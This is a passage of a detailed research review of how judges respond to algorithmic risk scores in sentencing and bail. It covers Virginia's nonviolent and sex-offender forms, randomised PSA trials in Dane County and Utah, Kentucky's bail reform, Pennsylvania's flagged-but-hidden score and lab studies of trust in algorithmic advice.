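Part of the explanation may be that sentences did not change much. In the 2019 paper, the incarceration rate in the highest-scoring fifth rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the middle fifth. Of 1,000 eligible defendants, 200 would be in the highest fifth. Judges would incarcerate 6 more of them and, if the total stayed the same, could release 6 people from the lowest fifth. Among people who avoided jail and prison, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest. The swap would therefore prevent about one person in 1,000 from reoffending, lowering the reoffending rate by 0.1 percentage points. Longer terms for people already going to prison might add a little more. No study of this size could detect such a small gain. The result shows that adopting the form brought no sizeable benefit,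 but not what would have happened if judges had relied on the scores far more.

Stevenson and Doleac put more emphasis on leniency towards the young. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a tool loses much of its potential if judges are reluctant to act on that part of the score. The simulations make this plausible, since actual sentences for young people departed furthest from the form. Stevenson and Doleac did not directly estimate how many offences this leniency allowed. They take the leniency as a sign that judges were pursuing aims other than preventing crime.

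Another possibility is that the tool predicted badly. The 2023 appendix reports an AUC of 0.579, which is low even for a sentencing tool. The researchers also built a much more complex model, a random forest that used race, exact age and many more details of the criminal record, but its AUC was only 0.591. The simple points form therefore ranked these similar defendants almost as well as the available facts allowed.

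In 2019 Stevenson and Doleac made the same point using R², the share of the variation in reoffending that a score explains. It was below 3%. But a low R² can understate how useful a score is. Suppose a tool divided defendants into two equal groups with true reoffending rates of 9% and 23%. Judges would surely want to know which group a defendant belonged to, yet the R² would be only about 4%, because nobody can tell who within each group will reoffend.

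The form's accuracy among released people might also differ from its accuracy among those whom judges usually imprison. To check this, the 2019 paper used a separate score that determines whether Virginia's guidelines recommend prison. Defendants just above the cutoff for a prison recommendation spent more of the following year locked up than those just below it, and the paper used the difference in new felony charges to estimate how much crime prison had prevented. A full year behind bars reduced the chance of a new felony charge by an estimated 14 percentage points for the third of defendants with the lowest risk scores, 23 points for the middle third and 27 points for the highest third. The form could therefore identify higher-risk people even among defendants near the cutoff. It is unknown whether the form gave judges any information they had not already worked out from the file.

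Prison might also have cancelled out the benefit by making people more likely to offend after release. The 2019 paper tested this at the risk-score cutoff. Defendants just above it were more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, but were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. If prison had made people more likely to offend, the defendants above the cutoff should have been more likely to face a new charge within seven years.

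The size of the three-year effect is hard to believe, though. The average sentence rose by less than two months at the cutoff. About 35% of defendants faced a new felony charge within three years, so keeping everyone locked up for two more months should have lowered that rate by perhaps 2 percentage points. Deterrence may explain some of the rest, but chance probably inflated the estimate, whose confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points. The effect was not statistically significant when the researchers counted new felony convictions instead of charges. The test makes it unlikely that prison greatly increased reoffending among people near the cutoff, but people with much higher scores may have responded differently.

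### Differences between judges

Diversion rates differed widely between courts, which the statewide averages don't show. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the strictest Virginia judges diverted about 20% of low-risk defendants and the most lenient almost 70%, with a median of about 40%. County rates ranged from 15% to 72%. Some of this variation must come from chance and differences in cases, but Stevenson and Doleac found no consistent regional pattern. They report similarly wide variation among bail judges in Kentucky.

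Judges also differed widely in how they said they used the form. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, a statewide survey by Monahan, Metz and Garrett (2018), half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent form's results, and 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience. Stevenson and Doleac recount that one judge told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics". A judge can consider a score and still reject the recommendation, so the survey answers are compatible with the low rate of diversion.

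A judge may also have nowhere to send a low-risk defendant. Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan (2019) tested this explanation in *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders*. As Stevenson and Doleac summarise the result, judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties with some alternative, such as mental health treatment. This suggests that recommending diversion leads to more diversions when the state also pays for places, but the difference could also arise because counties that fund treatment have judges who favour it. Lack of services can't be the whole explanation, since diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties.

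### Declining use

The form's influence seems to have faded quickly. In the 2019 paper, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and was smaller when the researchers moved the two-year window forward by one year. In most later periods, it was indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

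Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or that it attracted attention at first because it was new and officials were training people to use it. The falling share of diversions is weaker evidence than the shrinking jump because the Commission raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004. This added people with higher scores to the low-risk group, and judges may have been less willing to divert them. The decline also seems to have stopped. The Commission's figures for the year to June 2025 imply that judges gave an alternative sanction to about half of the defendants recommended for one, although the Commission may count these cases differently from the researchers.

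A 2013 revision also suggests that the scores had little influence. The Commission removed employment and marital status, two of the four largest contributors to the racial gap in scores, from the form. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration, sentence length, reoffending or racial disparities afterwards, though they mention this only briefly and don't show the estimates. If judges were paying little attention to the scores by then, a fairer score would have had little effect on sentences.

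### The fall in sentences for rape

The sex-offender form had the opposite effect to the one intended, at least for rape. In the before-and-after comparison, sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall, and the share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points, from 96%. The 2019 paper did find that defendants just above the form's first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 34% longer, as the Commission would have expected.

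If sentences jumped at the cutoff but fell on average, judges must have become considerably more lenient towards people with low scores. The size of the average fall in sentence length is uncertain, because Virginia had only about 250 rape convictions a year. The confidence interval runs from about 4% to more than a third. The estimated fall was 12% with three years of data instead of five, and 17% with seven, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level.

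Stevenson and Doleac considered whether the form had led judges to see sex offenders as less dangerous. That seems unlikely, because the form gives no reoffending rates and only places people in higher or lower categories. The researchers prefer an explanation that several judges suggested, which they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. A judge who gives a light sentence to a man who then commits another rape may face public anger, and Virginia's judges need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. A low score gives the judge an official second opinion to cite. This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers could not test it against alternatives.

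Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. One difference between sexual assault and rape is how the guidelines used the risk score. For rape, it changed only the top of the recommended range, but for sexual assault the Commission also made it part of the calculation of the ordinary recommended sentence. Judges could therefore have followed the sexual assault guidelines as closely as before and still imposed different sentences. The 2019 paper left sexual assault out of its before-and-after comparison because, after this change, the recommended sentence could no longer be used to check that the cases were similar.

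## What do trials and reforms in bail courts show about how judges respond?

The randomised trials of risk scores in court come from bail hearings, not sentencing. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) believed their trial, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, was the first to test how such scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. The trials rest on fewer assumptions than the Virginia estimates because chance alone decides which cases come with a score, so cases with and without one should otherwise be alike. But bail judges don't have to weigh punishment, so the trials are only indirect evidence about sentencing.

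### The Public Safety Assessment and its local table

Both trials described below tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions give judges its results. The tool uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

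The scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own table, called a Decision Making Framework, that converts them into recommendations on release, bail and supervision. The officials who write it consider state law, local services and how much risk they are willing to accept. A man who scores 3 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest might get a recommendation of release in one county and of cash bail in a stricter one.

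A trial of the PSA therefore tests the score and the local table together. A judge who rejects the recommendation may accept the risk estimate and disagree only with the county's policy. The results also may not hold in a county that uses the same scores with a different table.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner holds a hearing shortly after an arrest. The commissioner can release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but printed it only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and prosecutors couldn't see them in advance, so nobody could choose which cases had a printed PSA.

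The printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the facts they were based on. The commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

The first results covered 1,891 people arrested during the first year, counting only each person's first case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those that nobody had printed. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, so the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 9.5). Because most decisions matched even without the printout, the agreement rate alone would greatly exaggerate the tool's influence.

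The score probably matters most in close cases. PBS Wisconsin described a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner called the decision a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation to release him without conditions. The man came to his next hearing two months later but broke his promise to the court that October. A single case can't show whether the recommendation was good, so a trial is needed.

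The printout hardly changed the overall use of cash bail, which was 25% without it and 26% with it, because two opposite changes nearly offset each other. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners required it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, they required cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which show the same modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% were released on a signature bond without the PSA, compared with 45% with it. Most of the difference came from judges setting low cash bail ($500 or less) more often with the PSA. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout, so part of the effect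 may have come through their arguments.

The share of defendants with a new arrest before their case ended was 27% without the PSA and 28% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

### Did the commissioners' decisions improve?

A tool could help a judge choose the right people for release even if it left the number of arrests unchanged. This is difficult to test because of selective labels. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend or by requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, but researchers can observe only the first kind of error.

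Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the error rates of the two groups without knowing either rate. Suppose a share S of all defendants would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Let G be the share of all defendants whom commissioners released and who stayed out of trouble, and let R be the share whom they released and who had a new arrest. Then:

1. The share of defendants who faced bail needlessly is S − G.
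2. The total error rate is R + S − G.
3. Because of randomisation, S is about the same with and without the PSA, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

In the interim data, R was 21.3% and G was 53.1% with the PSA, compared with 22.4% and 52.4% without it. The error rate was therefore a little under 2 percentage points lower with the PSA. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with either a useful improvement or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes that the PSA predicts. The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious, but a judge may consider one worse than the other.

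In the interim data, the PSA also appeared to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues called this evidence only suggestive. The counts are small, with 41 of 196 women facing cash bail without the PSA and 33 of 204 with it.

### Why arrests did not change in Dane County

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't distinguish well between low-risk and high-risk people in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. This comparison may understate the tool's accuracy, because high-scoring people may have spent less time out of jail and so had fewer chances to miss a hearing.

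The second explanation is that bail has little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 people responded, the number with a new arrest would fall by less than one in 100. Even a much more accurate score could have had little effect on behaviour by changing bail decisions.

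The second explanation applies less well to sentencing. People can often pay low bail and go home, whereas a prison term prevents most new offences while it lasts. The finding that scores had no effect on arrests in Dane County is therefore weak evidence that using them at sentencing could not affect reoffending.

### The Utah trial

A larger trial took place in four Utah counties (Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan). The researchers randomised by defendant, so someone arrested again stayed in the same group. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on 9,855 people, again counting only each person's first arrest in the study. They mainly use the trial to develop "triage scores", which would account for how a person responds to each possible decision.

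Utah judges made the first decision without a hearing, so they heard nothing from the defendant or the lawyers. They logged into an online system and read the charges, the arresting officer's statement, the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run and, for about half the defendants, the PSA. The trial left out an unknown number of people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read.

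The judges were much harsher than the PSA. In cases where judges did not get the printout, the PSA recommended release 66.0% of the time, and in 52.7% of cases it recommended release but the judge required cash bail. Judges therefore required cash bail in 80% (52.7 / 66.0) of the cases where the PSA recommended release. When they got the printout, they still did so in 72% (46.1 / 64.1). With about 5,000 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain a fall of 8 percentage points.

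The next table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published results. The Utah figures for cash bail appear to include the few people whom judges held without bail.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Cash bail where PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
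| Cash bail where PSA did not recommend release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Decision matched recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by about 6 percentage points in both Dane and Utah, but cash bail fell only in Utah, by about 5 percentage points. Utah's judges were far stricter than the PSA. Dane's commissioners were already more lenient than the PSA, so following it more often did not reduce cash bail. A county that wants to predict the tool's effect on its jail population therefore needs to know how its judges' decisions compare with the recommendations. The average effect in other counties could even be in the opposite direction.

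Rearrests in Utah did not clearly change either. Based on the published rates, about 16% of people in the group without the PSA and 17% of those in the group with it were rearrested within two years. This gap could easily be due to chance.

The Utah trial is one of a series with similar designs. In January 2024, Griffin and colleagues said they were checking whether their two explanations also held at the other sites and would report combined results later.

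### Kentucky's reform

Both trials changed only what was in the file, while Kentucky also changed the law. The state had used some form of bail algorithm since the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. A law passed in February 2011 made the risk assessment mandatory from that June. It also made release without a secured financial bond the default for everyone with a low or moderate score, although judges could still decide otherwise.

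According to Stevenson and Doleac, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It actually rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants. Some judges did so for more than 70%, while others almost never did. The overall release rate was higher because some of the others could pay bail.

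Judges have also returned to old habits elsewhere. In Virginia, the jump in sentences at the cutoff faded after the first few years. In another study of bail, cited in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023), an initial fall in detention shrank after only a few months. A short evaluation may therefore overstate a tool's lasting effect. Averaging over a longer period, such as the 30 months of the Dane trial, could hide an effect that rose and later fell.

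Kentucky's experience is weaker evidence about the score itself than a trial would be, because the state introduced the mandatory assessment and the new default together, and other influences on bail may have changed over the same years. New Jersey's result is more encouraging but has the same problem. The state's jail population fell sharply after a broad bail reform that included risk assessment, so the fall cannot all be credited to the scores. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges and that two successive governors championed reform, whereas Kentucky's judges must win elections.

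Evidence from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also suggests that the policies around a score can matter more than the score. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most of the change in release conditions there came before staff had completed the PSA report, so judges' reading of the score can't explain most of it. The county was already using a different risk tool when it adopted the PSA in 2014, so, as MDRC acknowledges, the study can't show what happens when a court first receives scores.

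### Racial gaps between and within judges

Kentucky's reform benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright traced the gap to two causes. Judges in counties with mostly white defendants responded more to the new default than those in counties with more Black defendants. Individual judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants with the same score alike.

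Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite other bail studies in which judges' departures from the recommendation tended to favour white defendants. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, similarly reports that judges in New York City did not follow the recommendations and were not consistent across races.

Departures from a tool's recommendations can be very common. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues examined 1,990 cases in Prince William County, Virginia, which uses a different bail tool. The tool recommended detention for 7% of white defendants and 19% of Black defendants, but courts detained 45% and 60%. The data include no cases decided without the tool, so they can't be used to tell whether it widened or narrowed the racial gap.

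By contrast, the studies in Dane and Mecklenburg counties found no effect on racial disparities. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which provides information about the PSA, says that research so far does not associate adopting the tool with larger disparities. These findings are compatible with Kentucky's because a trial in one county can detect whether a commissioner follows the score more closely for white defendants, but not a racial gap that arises because judges in some counties respond to a reform and judges in others ignore it.

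### Cutoffs and pooled results

In a 2018 working paper, the economist Bo Cowgill used the regression discontinuity method described for Virginia to study bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, where judges received COMPAS scores labeled low, medium or high risk. Cowgill found that people just above a cutoff, who had the more serious label, spent longer in jail before trial than those just below it. This is good evidence that the label itself affected decisions. As in Virginia, though, a jump at the cutoff can't show whether the tool raised or lowered detention overall.

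A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues had more favourable results. It combined 22 observational studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending after a tool was introduced, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. If courts had been incarcerating 50 of every 100 people, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 39. If 30 of every 100 had been reoffending, an odds ratio of 0.85 would reduce that to about 27.

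These would be worthwhile gains, but Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. A court that adopts a tool often also adds services or sets a target for reducing detention, so the change measured in a before-and-after study may not be due to the tool alone. The trials are better evidence of the score's own effect, but they cover only one tool in two states.

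The evidence on race has the same weakness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 review of 21 articles found little sign that tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but it also found few good studies. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* notes that only about half of the articles were peer-reviewed and that most concerned tools used at the bail stage.

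### When a score in one case affects another

Both trials compared cases that came with a score to cases that did not, but the same judges decided both kinds. For example, a commissioner might notice from the printouts that the PSA usually recommends release for people with one missed court date, and begin to release such people in cases without a score too. Those cases would then no longer show how she would have decided without the tool.

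This kind of spillover would make the measured effect too small. If a commissioner would have agreed with the PSA in 65% of cases before the trial, and experience with the printouts raised that to 70% in untreated cases and 75% in treated ones, the measured effect would be 5 percentage points when the true effect was 10.

Imai and colleagues assumed that a score in one case does not influence the decision in another. They considered this reasonable because they analysed only first arrests, and they report some empirical support for it in an appendix. Using only first arrests prevents a person's earlier case from affecting a later one, but a judge could still learn from the scores in some defendants' cases and use what they learned in others. Randomising by defendant, as in Utah, does not prevent this either, and the Utah paper does not address it.

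The error can also go the other way, or depend on how often judges see the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticise the Dane design on these grounds. They say that only one judge took part in the experiment as first reported, and that someone who sees a score in half of all cases may ignore it for the sake of consistency. They model a judge's responsiveness, J, as the chance of following a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view. In the simplest version,

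J = 1 if the share of past cases with a score is above τ, and J = 0 otherwise

where τ is the judge's threshold for taking the tool seriously. If τ is 0.6, a trial that provides scores in half of all cases will find no effect. If the court then provides scores in every case, the judge will follow all the recommendations. Real judges are unlikely to switch so abruptly, but the example shows why a partial trial may not predict the effect of full use.

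Raji and Liu also consider two reasons why judges might respond less as they see more scores. A judge with limited capacity to act on high-risk labels may give each one less attention when the tool produces many of them. A judge who learns of the tool's mistakes may also lose trust in it. The designers' choice of cutoff affects both, since a lower cutoff produces more high-risk labels and usually more false alarms. Raji and Liu illustrated these effects with simulations based on the Dane data, so they have shown that the problem could matter but not how much it did.

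A better design would randomise at two levels. Researchers would randomly assign judges to receive scores in none, half or all of their cases, and would randomly choose which cases had scores in the middle group. Comparing that group's cases without scores to the cases of judges who never received scores would measure the spillover. This design requires many judges, so it would suit a state better than a single county.

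Dane County moved from partial to full use of the PSA when the trial ended. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that staff would print the PSA for all eligible people in custody from 3 January 2020. Researchers could compare decisions before and after that date to see whether commissioners responded more once every case had a score. But the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted courts and jails within about two months, so its effects would be hard to separate from those of the change.

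## Do judges trust risk scores too much or too little?

Virginia's judges rejected about half of the form's recommendations for leniency, and bail judges in Utah rejected even more of the PSA's. Whether they should have followed more of them depends on how good the rejected recommendations were. A judge trusts a score too much by following it when other evidence shows it is wrong, and too little by ignoring it when it would have improved the decision.

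### Four cases with the same agreement rate

Suppose two judges decide the same four invented cases, and both care only about the risk of reoffending.

| Case | Score | Other evidence | Best estimate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Nothing important | Low | Low | High |
| 2 | High | Most of the convictions counted belong to another man with the same name | Low | Low | High |
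| 3 | High | He is polite and well dressed in court | High | High | Low |
| 4 | Low | Last week he threatened to attack his former partner | High | High | Low |

Both judges agree with the score in two of the four cases, but Judge A is right in all four and Judge B in none. Judge B under-trusts the score in cases 1 and 3 and over-trusts it in cases 2 and 4. A third judge who copied every score would agree with it 100% of the time and be wrong in half the cases.

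Agreement rates also include cases in which the score made no difference, as the Dane County trial showed. To measure trust, researchers need to know what the judge would have thought without the score. In an experiment they can ask for an estimate, show the score and then ask again:

weight on the score = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates a 50% risk, sees a score of 20% and settles on 41%, the weight is (41 − 50) / (20 − 50), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

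The right weight to give a score depends on how accurate the judge and the score are. If their errors are unrelated and neither is too high or too low on average, the best weight is σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_S²), where σ_J and σ_S are the typical sizes of the judge's and the score's errors. Researchers would have to estimate these errors from groups of people. Suppose the judge is typically off by 20 percentage points and the score by 10. The best weight is then 400 / 500, or 0.8, so a judge who uses 0.3 trusts the score too little. If the same tool is typically off by 30 points in a new jurisdiction, the best weight falls to about 0.3, and her caution is justified. A court therefore can't know how far to trust a score until someone has tested the tool locally.

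Over-trust is easiest to test when a tool produces scores that researchers later find were wrong. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made some of the tool's scores incorrect. The workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, so they had noticed at least some of the errors from other information. This evidence comes from child welfare, and the workers could look up much of the data behind a score, which sentencing judges often can't do. The software faults in the Netherlands would allow a similar test of probation staff if the service rescored its old cases.

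### Pennsylvania's hidden score

Pennsylvania is the clearest case of judges not using a tool. In 2010 the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt one, and courts have had it since 1 July 2020. It scores people from 0 to 18 based on their age, gender, current offence, earlier convictions and juvenile record. It does not apply when the most serious offence is driving under the influence.

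The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) classifies offenders who score below 5 as low-risk and those who score 12 or more as high-risk. About 18% of offenders are low-risk, 4% are high-risk and 78% are in a "typical" group between them. The tool defines recidivism as a new arrest in Pennsylvania that leads to a conviction, within three years of release or of a sentence served in the community.

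Pennsylvania judges see neither the score nor the category. Software calculates the score when court staff prepare the ordinary guidelines form. If the score is low or high, the form includes the notation "Additional Information Recommended", as the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation* specifies. The notation is meant to prompt the judge to order more information, usually a presentence report, to help decide whether the defendant is suitable for an alternative to prison.

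Earlier designs gave judges far more detail. In April 2018 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing proposed requiring judges in many felony cases to consider a full risk summary, which would have listed the defendant's risk factors and category, the reoffending rate at each score and the tool's accuracy. The proposal met strong opposition. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) counts more than 100 pieces of public testimony between 2017 and 2019 and reports that they were overwhelmingly negative. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) reports that the objections concerned procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. Probation officers complained that extra reports would add to their workload.

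The commission removed the most disputed parts in its fifth proposal, in July 2019. It dropped a separate scale for crimes against a person because fewer than 5% of offenders went on to commit one and the scale produced too many false alarms. It raised the high-risk cutoff from 10 to 12, which reduced that group from about 16% of offenders to under 5%. It also removed the risk summary and every risk label, as the state bar association had suggested. The association had voted unanimously against the tool, but said judges did not need to see the risk results if the aim was to produce more reports.

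Removing the labels took useful information away from judges. The commission split one sample of 45,852 offenders into two nearly equal groups by score, and 15% of the lower group and 52% of the upper group reoffended, compared with an average of 34%. Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, who reviewed the tool for the commission, had recommended using it only to identify low-risk people, because nearly half of the high-risk predictions were wrong. The commission kept both categories, partly because it no longer planned to show judges which category an offender was in.

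The notation is ambiguous because it flags both low-risk offenders, who make up 18% of all offenders, and high-risk offenders, who make up 4%. About four in five of the people flagged are therefore low-risk, and a judge who took the notation as a warning would usually be mistaken. One judge told Pruss that people know the notation comes from a risk tool and so might wonder how dangerous the defendant is.

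### What the judges said

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, as well as probation officers and current and former commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so use among the other judges may well be even lower.

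The most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it didn't help. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Every judge already had a settled habit for ordering reports. Some ordered them in all trial cases, some in serious ones and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half said the reports were of little use, because in many counties they contain facts that a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. More than half would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending or how the tool calculates risk.

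Many judges also didn't know what the tool was. Some asked Pruss to show them where the notation appears on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two judges had some misconception about it, such as believing that it shows them a risk score. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed it.

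Judges usually raised general doubts about risk tools later in the interviews. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias or thought an experienced judge would do better than a tool. Seven of the 15 judges thought they sentenced better than other judges.

### Use since 2020

Pennsylvania's rules should produce good data on how judges use the tool. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts "shall use" the tool to identify cases, and judges must consider any additional information they receive. In every flagged case, the judge must record on the guidelines form whether the court received and considered such information. But the rules don't require a judge to order a report, so a court can comply fully even if the flag has no effect.

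The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* required the commission to analyse the tool's impact after its first year and to publish information on sentencing patterns and race. In an initial analysis in 2021, cited by Pruss, the commission found no change in how often judges ordered reports and no effect on sentences. The pandemic disrupted courts during that period, so these findings are weak evidence of how the tool would work in normal conditions, though they are consistent with the interviews.

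In September 2026, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still listed the tool but gave no figures on how often judges acted on the notation. The commission must revalidate the tool every three years, and its *Reports and Publications* page lists a revalidation, but the tool could pass even if no judge used it.

### Distrust or bad design?

Pruss attributes the disuse of risk scores in Pennsylvania to organisational causes: counties' differing habits with presentence reports, changes the commission made under pressure, and poor communication with judges. She considers two other explanations inadequate there. Psychologists often attribute algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, to a lack of confidence in its predictions. Some sociologists argue that professionals resist algorithms that threaten their discretion or let managers monitor them.

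Her best evidence comes from four judges who knew risk assessment well and supported it. Only one of them regularly consulted the state's tool. Some worked in counties where presentence reports already included the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which covers far more. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the Ohio system as "shinier and faster", so distrust of algorithms can't explain why that judge would ignore the state's tool.

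Distrust still played a large part earlier, when the commission removed the details because lawyers, campaigners and probation officers objected to them. Judges then found what remained useless. The interviews can't show which reason mattered most to each judge, since people may find it easier to call a tool useless than to admit they don't understand it. Pruss discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against the use of such technology, but her finding that judges ignored the tool does not depend on her view of it, and the commission's own analysis supports the finding.

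More detail might not have changed sentences either. Judges told Pruss that presentence reports had never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence, even when the reports included a detailed risk assessment. A better design would have to give judges information they lack, relevant to a choice they are willing to reconsider.

The judges who ignored the notation trusted the tool too little if a report would have led to a better sentence. But a report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant may spend that time in jail. If a judge already intends to give probation to a woman in custody for a minor theft, ordering a report could keep her in jail for two more months and then support the sentence she would have received anyway. One judge refused to let defendants wait another eight weeks in jail "because some computer program said so". In such a case, ignoring the tool is sensible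 even if its prediction is accurate.

The reports might be more valuable for defendants who would otherwise go to prison. The commission expected the tool to flag about 9,750 cases a year, about 1,000 of which would end in state prison. If some of those 1,000 people were low-risk and suitable for an alternative, judges who ignored the notation may have missed them. A trial could measure this by automatically providing reports in a random half of flagged cases and comparing sentences in the two halves.

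### Experiments with lay people and judges

Laboratory experiments can compare predictions made with and without a score, but many of the participants are not judges. Green and Chen (2019) recruited more than 500 people online for *Disparate Interactions*. Each participant read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a computer model's risk estimate.

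In the results that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, people who saw the model's estimate predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the model alone. On average they would have done better by copying the estimate, which is evidence that they trusted it too little. The profiles they were given contained little that the model did not already use, so they had few good reasons to depart from its estimate. A judge who has read the police report and heard from the lawyers may have better reasons.

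Participants also used the model differently depending on the defendant's race. Seeing its estimates reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but participants were more willing to raise their own estimates towards the model's for Black defendants and to lower them for white defendants. An accurate score can therefore widen a racial gap if people trust higher risk estimates more for one group than for another. Green and Chen also found that participants couldn't reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own, which left them no sound basis for deciding how much weight to give a score.

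Advice had an even smaller effect in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), in which lay participants predicted whether defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after receiving the computer's advice. That is a share of all cases, including those in which participants already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change. If they initially disagreed with it in 35% of cases, for example, they would have changed their predictions in one disagreement out of five.

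Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback didn't make them more likely to follow the advice. Judges rarely get feedback this quickly, so they are unlikely to learn from experience in court how much to trust a score.

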